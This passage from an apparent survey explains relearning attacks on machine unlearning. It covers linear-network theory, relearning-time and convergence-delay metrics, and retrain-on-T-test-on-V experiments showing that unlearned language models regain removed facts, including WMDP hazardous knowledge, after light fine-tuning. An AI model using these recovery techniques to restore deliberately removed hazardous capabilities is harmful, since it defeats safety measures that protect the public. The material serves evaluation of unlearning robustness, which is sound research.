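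Stone and Jupp also proved that, on average, learning new associations helps no more than relearning old ones. This fits the keyboard experiment, in which people who learned new items recovered less. The two-association example shows why. Replace the second association with a new one that has the same overlap $c$, and let $g$ be the mean squared error that the undamaged network would have made on it. After training on the new association, the expected error on the first is

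$$s^2(1-c^2)+c^2g$$

New learning helps if $g$ is smaller than $s^2$. If the undamaged network already handled the new association well, $g$ is close to zero, and training on it works almost as well as relearning an old one.

### When relearning makes things worse

A year later, Stone and Jupp changed how the network forgot and obtained the opposite result. Suppose every weight decays towards zero by a fraction $k$ instead of drifting at random, so that $w_0$ becomes $(1-k)w_0$. The answer to $x_1$ shrinks to $(1-k)d_1$. If the targets are independent, with mean zero and unit variance, its expected squared error is $k^2$.

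The forgetting vector is now $v=-kw_0$, which means that $v\cdot x_1=-kd_1$ and $v\cdot x_2=-kd_2$. Relearning the second association works exactly as before, so the error on the first becomes $-k(d_1-c\,d_2)$. Its expected square is

$$k^2(1+c^2)$$

If the weights have decayed by half and the overlap between the inputs is 0.6, relearning the second association raises the expected error on the first from 0.25 to 0.34. This happens because decay gives each association an error proportional to its own target. The targets are unrelated, so correcting one answer only disturbs the other. Random noise, by contrast, gives overlapping inputs related errors, so fixing one helps to fix the other.

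When $k=1$, all the weights are zero, so the network is blank, and teaching it one random association doesn't help it with another. Partial decay is a milder version of the same situation.

Stone and Jupp ran simulations with 100 inputs and two sets of 50 associations. They predicted that relearning one set would double the error on each association in the other, from $k^2$ to $2k^2$. Average performance over 100 simulations worsened with $k$, as they expected.

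The reversal depends on the targets being unrelated. If they instead have correlation $\rho$, the error after relearning is $k^2(1-2c\rho+c^2)$, so when the overlap is positive, relearning helps again once $\rho$ exceeds $c/2$. This is generalization in Atkins and Murre's sense, because similar inputs now tend to have similar answers and a blank network would benefit too.

Stone and Jupp point out that nobody knows whether people forget learned behaviors because connections decay or because random changes build up over time. Their theorems therefore can't settle the mixed results on human recovery.

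Unlearning methods generally don't add random noise or shrink all the weights. In the linear network, gradient-based unlearning of the two associations can move the weights only along $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the forgetting vector is $v=ax_1+bx_2$. Relearning the second association then changes the squared error on the first from $(a+bc)^2$ to $a^2(1-c^2)^2$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the expected error falls from $s^2(1+c^2)$ to $s^2(1-c^2)^2$. With an overlap of 0.6, it falls by about 70%, almost twice the drop for random noise. But if $b=-a$ and the overlap is positive, relearning increases the error. Even in this simple model, relearning one association can reduce or increase the error on the other, depending on the changes the unlearning method made across the forget set.

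### From linear networks to language models

Language models aren't linear, but for a small enough change in the weights, a model's outputs change roughly in proportion to that change, so a version of the linear argument applies. This version replaces the overlap between two inputs with the overlap between two gradients, which measures how much a training step on one text alters the model's predictions on another. The neural tangent kernel is the collection of all these overlaps.

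The formula for new associations suggests how harmless text could restore removed knowledge. The original model predicted most ordinary text fairly well, so $g$ is small. If unlearning damaged some of those predictions, fine-tuning on ordinary text repairs them, and this may pull the weights back towards their old values. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) attributes the return of deleted facts in knowledge graphs to this kind of repair.

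Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of benign relearning in language models. Applied to unlearning, their theory follows the probability $S$ that a model's response does not reveal the removed knowledge. Unlearning raises $S$ and relearning lowers it. To first order, the effect of the relearn set on $S$ depends on the quantity

$$(\tilde\pi^{+}-\tilde\pi^{-})^{\top}K\,p$$

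Here $p$ is the distribution of next tokens in the relearn set, and $K$ is the tangent kernel. The vector $\tilde\pi^{-}$ contains the model's next-token probabilities when its response will go on to reveal the knowledge, and $\tilde\pi^{+}$ contains them when it won't. A negative value pushes $S$ down. A second term, which Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, depends on the model's current predictions and tends to reverse earlier fine-tuning.

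Unlearning may make revealing responses rare without changing what they would contain. For example, a model might almost never start to name Al-Kuwaiti's second book, but still give the right title when it does. The gradient from text on a related topic can overlap more with the gradients of these revealing responses than with those of other responses. Training on that text would then make the revealing responses more likely, even if the text never mentions the title.

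Huang and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, and their experiments concern sentiment and safety training. In one, they fine-tuned models on positive film reviews, then on negative ones until the models' output was no more positive than at the start, and then on positive ones again. Models that had spent longer on the first round adapted faster in the third, which resembles savings. The researchers also looked for a trace of the first round before the third began.

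In one set of runs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the average log-probability per token of the first-round reviews was −3.000 before any of this training. After training on the negative reviews had returned the model's behavior to its starting point, the average was −2.893 if the first round had lasted 128 steps and −2.874 if it had lasted 1,024. Much of the increase from −3.000 may reflect familiarity with film reviews in general, since the second round used them too. The difference between the shorter and longer first rounds is smaller but is better evidence of a trace of those specific reviews, and the longer round gave the higher average in all three sets of runs.

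The theory assumes that training steps are small and that the pattern of gradient overlaps stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. It covers methods such as GA and NPO that change token probabilities, but not RMU, which scrambles activations. It also covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, because the overlaps are not stable during pretraining. TOFU's facts about invented writers meet this condition, but the Harry Potter books and the hazardous knowledge behind WMDP do not, since models mostly learn that material in pretraining. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so they tested only whether behavior changed in the predicted direction.

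The linear theorems show that knowledge can return without being in the relearn set or inferable from it, but they are much less useful for predicting how much will return. If random noise had removed facts from a model with 7 billion weights, and those facts overlapped only by chance, relearning a few hundred of them would restore almost none of the others. A large recovery would require facts with much stronger gradient overlap, or unlearning that changed the weights in only a few directions. The theorems also concern average squared error, while relearning tests usually score the model's answer. Fine-tuning could make a removed title ten times more probable, and another title could still be the most probable answer.

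## Retraining on the removed data: how few samples and steps

The oldest relearning test for modern networks is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set, or on a sample of it, and measure how much training it takes to restore the old performance. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers use this test often, and that unlearned models regain much of what they lost after fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set.

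### Counting steps and examples

Let $A_0$ be the original model's accuracy on the forget set and $A(k)$ the unlearned model's accuracy after $k$ steps of relearning. Relearning time is the smallest number of steps that restores a chosen share $\rho$ of the original accuracy:

$$T_\rho=\min\{k: A(k)\geq \rho A_0\}$$

To measure relearning sample efficiency, the tester trains separate copies of the unlearned model on relearn sets of different sizes and records the smallest set that brings a copy to $\rho A_0$. A model can relearn from few examples and still need many steps, such as 500 passes over ten examples.

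Both numbers depend on choices that the tester makes. Suppose a model originally scores 80%, and two imaginary unlearning methods, A and B, lower its score to 20% and 50%. During relearning, the scores in percent follow these curves:

$$A(k)=80-60e^{-k/20},\qquad B(k)=80-30e^{-k/40}$$

The table gives the relearning time for several thresholds. The last column shows the times when the tester halves the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so halving it means each step makes half as much progress along the curve.

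| Share of original accuracy | Score needed | Steps, method A | Steps, method B | Steps, method A at half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| 75% | 60% | 22 | 17 | 44 |
| 90% | 72% | 41 | 53 | 81 |
| 95% | 76% | 55 | 81 | 109 |

Method B looks easier to undo than method A at a threshold of 75%, but harder at 90%. The learning rate matters just as much, since the same model takes 41 steps at one rate and 81 at another. Relearning times from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same threshold, learning rate and number of examples per step.

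### From image classifiers to Harry Potter

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) made early use of relearning time in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, a paper on image classifiers. They counted it in epochs, or full passes through the data. Their opening example is a network that recognizes handwritten digits and has had its output for "9" deleted. The network now assigns every 9 to some other digit, but it may still contain all the information it had about nines. They wanted a stricter standard, under which an attacker could compute nothing from the weights that would distinguish the network from one trained without the removed data.

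They also point out that anyone can guess some properties of data they have never seen, such as that removed images of faces probably show two eyes. Forgetting concerns only the additional information the weights hold about the removed images. This matters for relearning because a network that has learned the general features of faces will learn a particular face quickly, whether or not it was trained on that face before.

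*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) also lists a 2023 paper by Tarun and colleagues, again on image classifiers, among the early uses of the test. In the 2024 WMDP paper, Li and colleagues applied the test to hazardous knowledge and found that their own unlearning method did not stop fine-tuning from restoring performance.

In the same year, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. The unlearned model started 77% below the original Llama-2 on Familiarity, the GPT-4 score that Eldan and Russinovich had used. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 800 sentences from the first three books and, in a separate run, on 8,000 (about 1% and 10% of the whole series). With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to Llama-2's score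 before fine-tuning, but it still trailed the copy of Llama-2 fine-tuned on the same sentences.

The comparison with the fine-tuned Llama-2 is fairer, because training on thousands of sentences of Harry Potter should make any model sound more familiar with the books. By that comparison, unlearning still had some effect after relearning, though perhaps not on knowledge. Lynch and colleagues found that, even before relearning, the unlearned model answered trivia questions about as well as the original did, and slightly better when the questions called for short answers. They suspect that the Familiarity score overstates how well this unlearning method works, because a high score requires the books' distinctive names and terms, which the method trained the model to avoid. Some of what the 8,000 sentences restored may have been the model's tendency to use those names.

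### Relearning after one request and after many

Xu and colleagues used the test on a much larger scale. They made Yi-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, unlearn abstracts of scientific papers and computer code, and made Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems. Their six main methods were:

- GA;
- gradient difference, which they label GA+GD;
- GA with a penalty on any change in the model's predictions on the retain set (GA+KL);
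- NPO;
- NPO with the same penalty (NPO+KL);
- random labels, which trains the model on the forget set with random tokens in place of the correct ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a relearn set the same size as the forget set, although an attacker who needs that much data is not relying on only a few samples.

Yi-6B originally scored 78.9% on the forget set. After a single unlearning request, GA lowered this to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. GA+KL lowered it to between 66.2% and 71.0%, and random labels to between 74.3% and 77.7%. One round of fine-tuning on the whole forget set brought both the GA+KL and random-label models back to about 77%, though the random-label model had little accuracy to recover.

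Developers may receive deletion requests one after another, so Xu and colleagues also simulated sequences of up to 100 requests. With GA and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, 100 requests reduced accuracy to 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set. Relearning on the accumulated forget sets raised accuracy to 80.0% and 65.0%, close to the original 78.9% and 65.5%. With a learning rate six times higher, both scores fell to zero, and relearning raised them only to 2.1% and 1.8%. The scores after unlearning therefore poorly predicted which model would recover.

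Milder attempts at recovery failed on these collapsed models. In another run of 100 requests, GA reduced forget-set accuracy to zero. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or less when researchers rephrased the prompts, added a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions), showed the model five examples from the forget set or stored its weights at lower precision. Relearning raised it to 78.2%. Tests that leave the weights nearly unchanged can therefore make an unlearned model seem to have lost far more knowledge than it has.

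### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues sort these outcomes by two criteria. Let $E_0$, $E_u$ and $E_r$ be the accuracy of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and define

$$\Delta_u=E_0-E_u,\qquad \Delta_r=E_0-E_r$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero. The table gives an example of each combination from Yi-6B.

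| Regime | Example | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | GA+KL, one request | 71.0% | about 77% | 58.5% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | GA, 100 requests, low learning rate | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | GA, 100 requests, high learning rate | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | GA+GD with selected weights, 50 requests | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% |

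Developers want irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which the model permanently loses the forget set and keeps everything else. The example in the table is weaker than it looks because its relearn set contained none of the removed data.

The regimes describe particular runs more than they describe methods. GA produced both reversible and irreversible collapse, depending on the learning rate. Xu and colleagues set no numerical boundaries, which they say is difficult because the boundaries depend on the method and the task. Many results fall in between. After 100 requests at the high learning rate, relearning raised NPO from 37.8% to 57.0% and RMU from 2.3% to 45.5%. Both recoveries were large but far from complete. After six requests at that rate, NPO had lost little forget-set accuracy, and relearning didn't restore what it had lost (71.6% before relearning, 71.2% after), yet the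 researchers also class this result as reversible.

Some relearned models did better than the original. NPO+KL reached 83.8% on the forget set in two of the 100-request settings, almost five points above the starting score. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have acted as regularization, strengthening features that relearning could then use. A simpler explanation is that the relearned model had just received extra training on the forget set, while the original had not. Giving the original model the same extra training would help distinguish these explanations.

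### Forget, retain and unrelated data

Xu and colleagues compared sources of relearning data by fine-tuning copies of the Yi-6B model that GA had reduced to 0% accuracy. They trained each copy on the forget set, the retain set or unrelated general text, and varied the size of the relearn set from 10% to 100% of the forget set's size. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the forget set.

| Size of relearn set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
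|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining on a tenth of the removed data restored 85% of the original accuracy, while the same amount of retain data or unrelated text restored almost none. At every dataset size, the removed data restored the most accuracy, followed by retain data and then unrelated text.

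The threshold affects these results much as it did the invented curves. If the threshold is half of the original accuracy, or 39.5%, the smallest sufficient relearn set is 10% for forget data, 60% for retain data and 100% for unrelated text. Unrelated text falls less than a point short at 60%. If the threshold is 80% of the original accuracy, retain data and unrelated text both need the full 100%, so they look equally efficient. If it is 90%, unrelated text does not reach it even at 100%.

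It is hard to say how much removed knowledge came back after fine-tuning on unrelated text. A model that scores 0% on scientific abstracts and code has probably lost much more than those documents, and in the similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, GA also destroyed performance on the retain set. Fine-tuning on any ordinary text could repair such a model's general ability to predict language, and the repaired model would then score well above zero even on abstracts it had never seen. Xu and colleagues give no score for a model never trained on the removed data, so much of the 65.7% could come from general ability.

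The large advantage of forget data is ambiguous too, since some of it may come from teaching the model the same documents afresh.

### An apparently irreversible case

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never saw irreversible forgetting that spared the retain set. They saw it only with a different unlearning method and a weaker relearning attack. The method combines GA+GD with WAGLE, which identifies the most influential weights and updates only those. In one run of 50 requests on Yi-6B, it reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on the retain set. Relearning on retain data equivalent to 25 requests raised forget-set accuracy to only 46.9%.

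The result in the table of regimes came from a run at twice the learning rate, with unrelated text as the relearn set. When the researchers repeated the test with unrelated text on two other models, forget-set accuracy rose from 48.5% to 53.2% on Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.6% to 49.8% on Llama-3-8B. The models had originally scored 78.3% and 76.4%, respectively.

None of these runs used the forget set for relearning, so the attacks may have been too weak to recover knowledge that was still there. In the earlier comparison, retain data restored little to the collapsed GA model until a lot of it was used. The relearn set in the first WAGLE run was only half the size of the forget set. Xu and colleagues call the result only "seemingly" irreversible. Relearning on a sample of the forget set would be the obvious next test, since 10% of it was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

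They also looked for a way to predict recovery without running the relearning itself. Their mean PCA distance measures how far a model's activations have moved from those of the original, averaged over its layers. For GA on Yi-6B, this distance was about 133 after 100 requests at the high learning rate, where relearning failed, and about 12 and 10 at two lower rates, where it succeeded. The measure separated two collapsed models with similar accuracy.

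But no single size of activation shift separates the models that relearn from those that don't. In one run, GA shifted Qwen3-14B's activations by about 40, and relearning still restored accuracy to 77.0%. In another, NPO shifted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations by only 1.3, yet accuracy after relearning reached at most 43.6%. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to comparisons that use the same source and amount of relearning data.

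### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that needs no threshold. Instead of recording when the model reaches a target, they add up its excess error over the whole course of relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi^*\right]$$

Here $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ epochs of relearning, and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. A model that relearns slowly accumulates more excess error and gets a higher score. The tests on image classifiers define error as one minus accuracy and run relearning for 100 epochs.

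For the two invented curves, the score is close to the area between each curve and its final level. With accuracy as a fraction, this area is $0.6\times20=12$ for method A and $0.3\times40=12$ for method B. The two methods therefore score as equally easy to undo, which seems reasonable since each looked better at some thresholds. But the score doesn't show that one model starts lower and recovers faster. It also still depends on the learning rate, because halving the rate doubles both areas.

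In one comparison by Tran and Woo, a classifier retrained without the forget set scored 44.91, random labels scored 30.82, and SCRUB scored 8.37. The original model, trained further on the retain set, scored 4.32. It relearned the forget-set images very quickly, presumably because it had lost little of what it had learned about them.

The researchers also varied the learning rate over a 100-fold range. The methods mostly kept the same ranking, but when the forget set consisted of whole classes of images, the lowest rate made the scores nearly indistinguishable. If the rate is too low, 100 epochs may not be enough for differences between the models to appear, while too high a rate may prevent relearning from converging.

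A high score does not establish that the information is gone. Tran and Woo prove an upper bound on the delay for gradient descent, under the simplifying assumption that the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl):

$$\mathrm{RCD}\leq\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(L_u-L^*\right)$$

$L_u$ is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, and $L^*$ is the lowest achievable loss. The fraction is the condition number, which is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction divided by the curvature in its flattest. When it is large, gradient descent makes slow progress. A developer can therefore raise the bound without erasing anything, either by increasing the initial loss or by making the model harder to train. A damaged model can also relearn slowly. SALUN, another method in the comparison, had fairly high delay scores when the forget set was a random selection of images, but with 30%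 of the data removed, its accuracy on the retain set was 57%, compared with 93% for the never-trained model.

Relearning speed also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method that uses gradient ascent and random noise in the weights to slow relearning. It worked well on image classifiers that relearned by stochastic gradient descent. When they applied it to the image generator Stable Diffusion and relearned with Adam, a widely used optimizer, adding both components made relearning slightly faster. The delay score fell from 538 to 517 for one base method and from 530 to 507 for another. An attacker can choose the optimizer, so slow relearning under one optimizer offers limited protection.

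### Leaked answers and missing references

When the relearn set is the whole forget set, it contains the answers to the test, so a correct answer afterward is not evidence that the model retained any of the removed knowledge. Using only a sample of the forget set reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because documents on one subject often repeat the same facts. Deeb and Roger point out that a larger sample makes the attack stronger but also leaks more answers. To avoid this, they test the model on removed facts that are absent from the relearn set.

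Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time. Relearning time gives $L_t$ in Ebbinghaus's savings formula but not $L$, the effort of learning the material for the first time. Suppose an unlearned model recovers in 41 steps. If a model never trained on the material needs 400 steps to reach the same score, the savings are 90%, and the unlearned model has almost certainly kept some of the knowledge. If the never-trained model needs only 45 steps, the savings are 9%, and the fast recovery is little evidence that the unlearned model kept anything.

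The same number of examples and steps can mean different things on different datasets, because the retrained generator used as the reference can behave very differently from one to another. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image generators on 20 examples of the removed material for 50 steps and compared them with generators retrained without it. On MNIST (handwritten digits), every unlearned generator produced the removed digit less often after this attack than the retrained one did. On CelebA (celebrity faces), the removed attribute came back more readily in one type of unlearned generator than in its retrained counterpart. Each result comes from a single attack and 128 generated images, so small differences could be noise.

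Relearning time can still help estimate how much computing power an attack would take. Deeb and Roger describe it as a test of whether someone with limited computing power could make the model useful again at the unlearned task. But an attacker who already has the forget set could also use it to fine-tune another open model. The relevant measure for a developer deciding whether to release the unlearned model is therefore how much training that attacker would save by starting from it.

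## Retraining on some removed facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger randomly divide the removed facts into two groups, T and V, to keep the test answers out of the relearn set. The developer makes the model unlearn both groups, the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the tester asks only about V. If T gives no clues to V, any improvement on V beyond what luck and practice with the question format explain must come from information that was still in the weights.

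Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT. The attacker can train on hundreds of facts without invalidating the test. The tester doesn't need to compare against a model that was never trained on the facts, so the method works for knowledge learned in pretraining.

### A definition of removal

The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and all the training text gave that year. If unlearning had completely removed the date, the unlearned weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Deeb and Roger use this as their definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, removal means that

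$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. For example, anyone with a rough idea of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning one date won't change that.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a model with billions of weights, but an attacker's accuracy puts a lower limit on it. Take a question with four equally likely answers, so that the correct one carries two bits. If the attacker picks it with probability $p$, and T gives no clues, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

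$$I \geq 2-H(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3$$

where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The limit is zero at $p=0.25$, about 0.49 bits at $p=0.64$ and about 1.37 bits at $p=0.9$. High accuracy therefore proves that information remains. Low accuracy proves much less, because a better attacker might extract more. For this reason, Deeb and Roger's ideal score for an unlearning method is the accuracy on V that the best possible attack achieves, although in practice they test only RTT.

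### Four sets of facts

Each of their datasets has five groups of 157 facts. Four groups (628 facts) make up T, and the fifth makes up V. They ran every test with two different choices of V and averaged the results.

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU contains academic exam questions, which they sorted into ten categories with little in common. Four categories went into T, one into V and five into the retain set.
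- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 questions from the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They removed questions that test a skill and used a measure of text similarity to discard possible duplicates. The filter was so strict that most of the discarded questions were not really duplicates.
- Random Birthdays contains invented names with random years of birth. A model has to learn these by fine-tuning before it can unlearn them.

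Deeb and Roger ran unlearning on plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from multiple-choice questions. They retrained and tested the models on the questions themselves, because they wanted models to unlearn facts and not just one way of asking about them.

Their main model was Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong choices. Their main results include only unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by 5% or less.

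### A case with dates

Two of the facts in Years are that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose the random split puts the first fact in T and the second in V. The developer makes the model unlearn both dates. The attacker then fine-tunes it on 628 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, including one that asks whether Juan Carlos became king in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978. Finally, the tester asks the model when Pac-Man came out.

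Knowing the year Spain got its king doesn't help anyone work out when an arcade game was released. If the retrained model now chooses 1980 for the game, it either guessed correctly or still had the date in its weights. One answer isn't enough to tell which, but a model that was only guessing should get about 39 of 157 questions right, so a much higher score would be evidence that it still had the facts.

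Practice with multiple-choice questions may raise a model's score even if it never unlearned anything. Deeb and Roger therefore give the original model the same retraining and compare the two:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after RTT}}$$

Suppose the original model gets 110 of the 157 questions right after retraining, and the unlearned model gets 42 right before retraining and 99 after. The recovery rate is then 99/110, or 90%.

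The formula does not subtract lucky guesses, so a model that had lost every date would still score about 39/110, or 35%. Subtracting 39 from both numbers lowers the recovery rate in the example from 90% to about 85%. The correction is much larger when the recovery rate is low.

### Knowledge from pretraining

On Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. Each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, and Deeb and Roger reported results for the learning rate that scored best on V, which probably overstates the attack's success a little. Neither problem is large enough to explain the result. Unlearning with random incorrect answers had lowered accuracy less than the other two methods, so there was less to recover.

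Stronger unlearning made little difference. On Years, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the removed dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%. Retraining also recovered most of what the Zephyr-7B model had lost when Li and colleagues treated it with RMU.

Later studies have reused the design with similar results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that applying RMU to Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on Years from 68.4% to 33.0%, and that retraining on T raised it back to 64.3%.

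In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested five standard methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows their models' accuracy on dates and birthdays. Before unlearning, accuracy was 63.2% on Years and 99.3% on Random Birthdays.

| Method | Years, unlearned | Years, after RTT | Birthdays, unlearned | Birthdays, after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.9% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 87.2% |
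| Gradient difference | 25.9% | 68.3% | 64.9% | 80.2% |
| RMU | 24.2% | 68.3% | 36.3% | 88.5% |
| Random incorrect answer | 18.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| NPO | 26.5% | 67.7% | 71.3% | 78.3% |

On Years, four of the five models did better after retraining than the original model did before unlearning. They can hardly have recovered more dates than the original knew, so the extra accuracy probably comes from practice with the question format. Guo and colleagues measure recovery as the rise in accuracy after retraining, which counts gains from this practice as recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger's ratio largely avoids this problem because the original model gets the same practice.

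### Checking that the facts are independent

The design works only if T contains nothing that helps with V. To check this for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the difference is probably luck, since the best of several runs tends to be above the average.

They could not run the same check on the other three datasets, because there is no copy of Llama 3 trained without those facts. For these datasets, the argument that the facts are independent of one another depends on how they chose the questions. That argument is strong for dates of unrelated events but weaker for WMDP.

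Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used the same 80/20 split on a smaller selection of WMDP questions. They suspected that a model could answer some of these without knowing the subject. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, but in only 14% of the other cybersecurity questions. Retraining on T could teach a model to favor long answers, which would raise its score on V even if the two groups shared no facts. Favoring long answers would not help on Years, where every option is a four-digit number, so the high recovery there is better evidence that knowledge survived.

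Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some relearning tests add a lot of new information to the model, which casts doubt on findings that unlearning was shallow. They propose a principle of minimal information injection, under which a test should not add new information to the unlearned model. Even when the model is retrained on some facts and tested on others, retraining can teach it the format of the questions and the habits of whoever wrote them.

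### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a very different result on the birthdays, the only facts that their model had learned through fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% after retraining, the models unlearned with those two methods got less than about 35% of the answers right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2%, so retraining restored almost none of the removed knowledge.

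An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper had reported the opposite. The first version of the dataset listed some names more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned information. A peer reviewer asked about duplicate names, which led Deeb and Roger to find the error. Once they replaced the duplicates, recovery mostly disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answers.

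They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks that rely on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, will make some unlearning methods look more robust than they are on knowledge from pretraining. The model may instead have stored each random birthday separately, so that retraining on some had no effect on the others. However, the dates of unrelated historical events have little more in common than random birthdays do, and retraining on some of those dates did restore others.

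Guo and colleagues' results make the overall findings less clear. After gradient ascent, their Llama model scored 23.5% on birthdays, and retraining raised this to 87.2%. Three of the other methods had left accuracy above 60%, so those models had much less to recover. On Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 96.1%, gradient difference lowered accuracy to 32.5%, and retraining raised it to only 46.5%. Differences in model and unlearning strength may explain some of the disagreement. If Guo and colleagues used the early version of the dataset, its duplicate names could also be responsible. It is still unclear whether fine-tuned facts are generally easier to remove.

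### Book titles and Hermione Granger

Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, unlearn ten of these authors, including Al-Kuwaiti. The relearn set mentioned only one book by each author. An attack on an author succeeded if the model produced at least one of the titles left out of the relearn set.

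They ran a similar experiment on Harry Potter. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the novels and related material, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make it unlearn them. They took the relearn set from one of the novels and removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". They then tested the model on ten questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves' rights, for example, an unlearned model answered "Emily", and the relearned model answered correctly.

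In both experiments, Hu and colleagues achieved success rates above 70% when the unlearning had been shallow, but the rates fell with more unlearning steps before the attack. On TOFU, they also fell if relearning went on for more than about 40 steps. For a model given 30 steps of unlearning, the success rate was 40% after 30 steps of relearning, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. These differences are small, since the test included only ten authors, but the model's answers indicate why the rate fell.

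After 15 steps, the model named Al-Kuwaiti's second book as "Chenabao Boyoungou". After 30, it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*. After 48, it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a distorted version of *Promise by the Seine*, the one title in the relearn set. The model had begun to overfit, repeating what it had just been trained on. The same thing happened with the house-elf question, which the model answered correctly after 400 steps but incorrectly, with "Dolores Umbridge", after 1,600. A tester who checks only at the end of a long run could therefore miss knowledge that had come back earlier. Deeb and Roger reduce this risk by measuring accuracy after every pass through T and reporting the highest value.

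The scoring on TOFU is strict. When asked for a book by Aysha Al-Hashim, one relearned model answered "The Whispering Heart" instead of *The Whisper of Hearts*. Hu and colleagues counted this as a failure, although the model had clearly kept part of the title. The Harry Potter test is easier to pass by accident, because the answer to all ten questions is Hermione, one of the main characters. A model that named her in reply to any question about the series would get full marks. In another example, Hu and colleagues removed the first names "Ron" and "Hermione" from the text but left the surnames. The relearned model matched both first names to the right surnames, which is harder to explain as a tendency to name one character.

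Recovery also depended on how closely the missing item was tied to the relearn set. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of common first names, in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side between one and seven times. They made the model unlearn the lists and then retrained it on copies that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in the original list, in 97% of tests when it had appeared five times, in 23% when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

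### Why unrelated facts come back together

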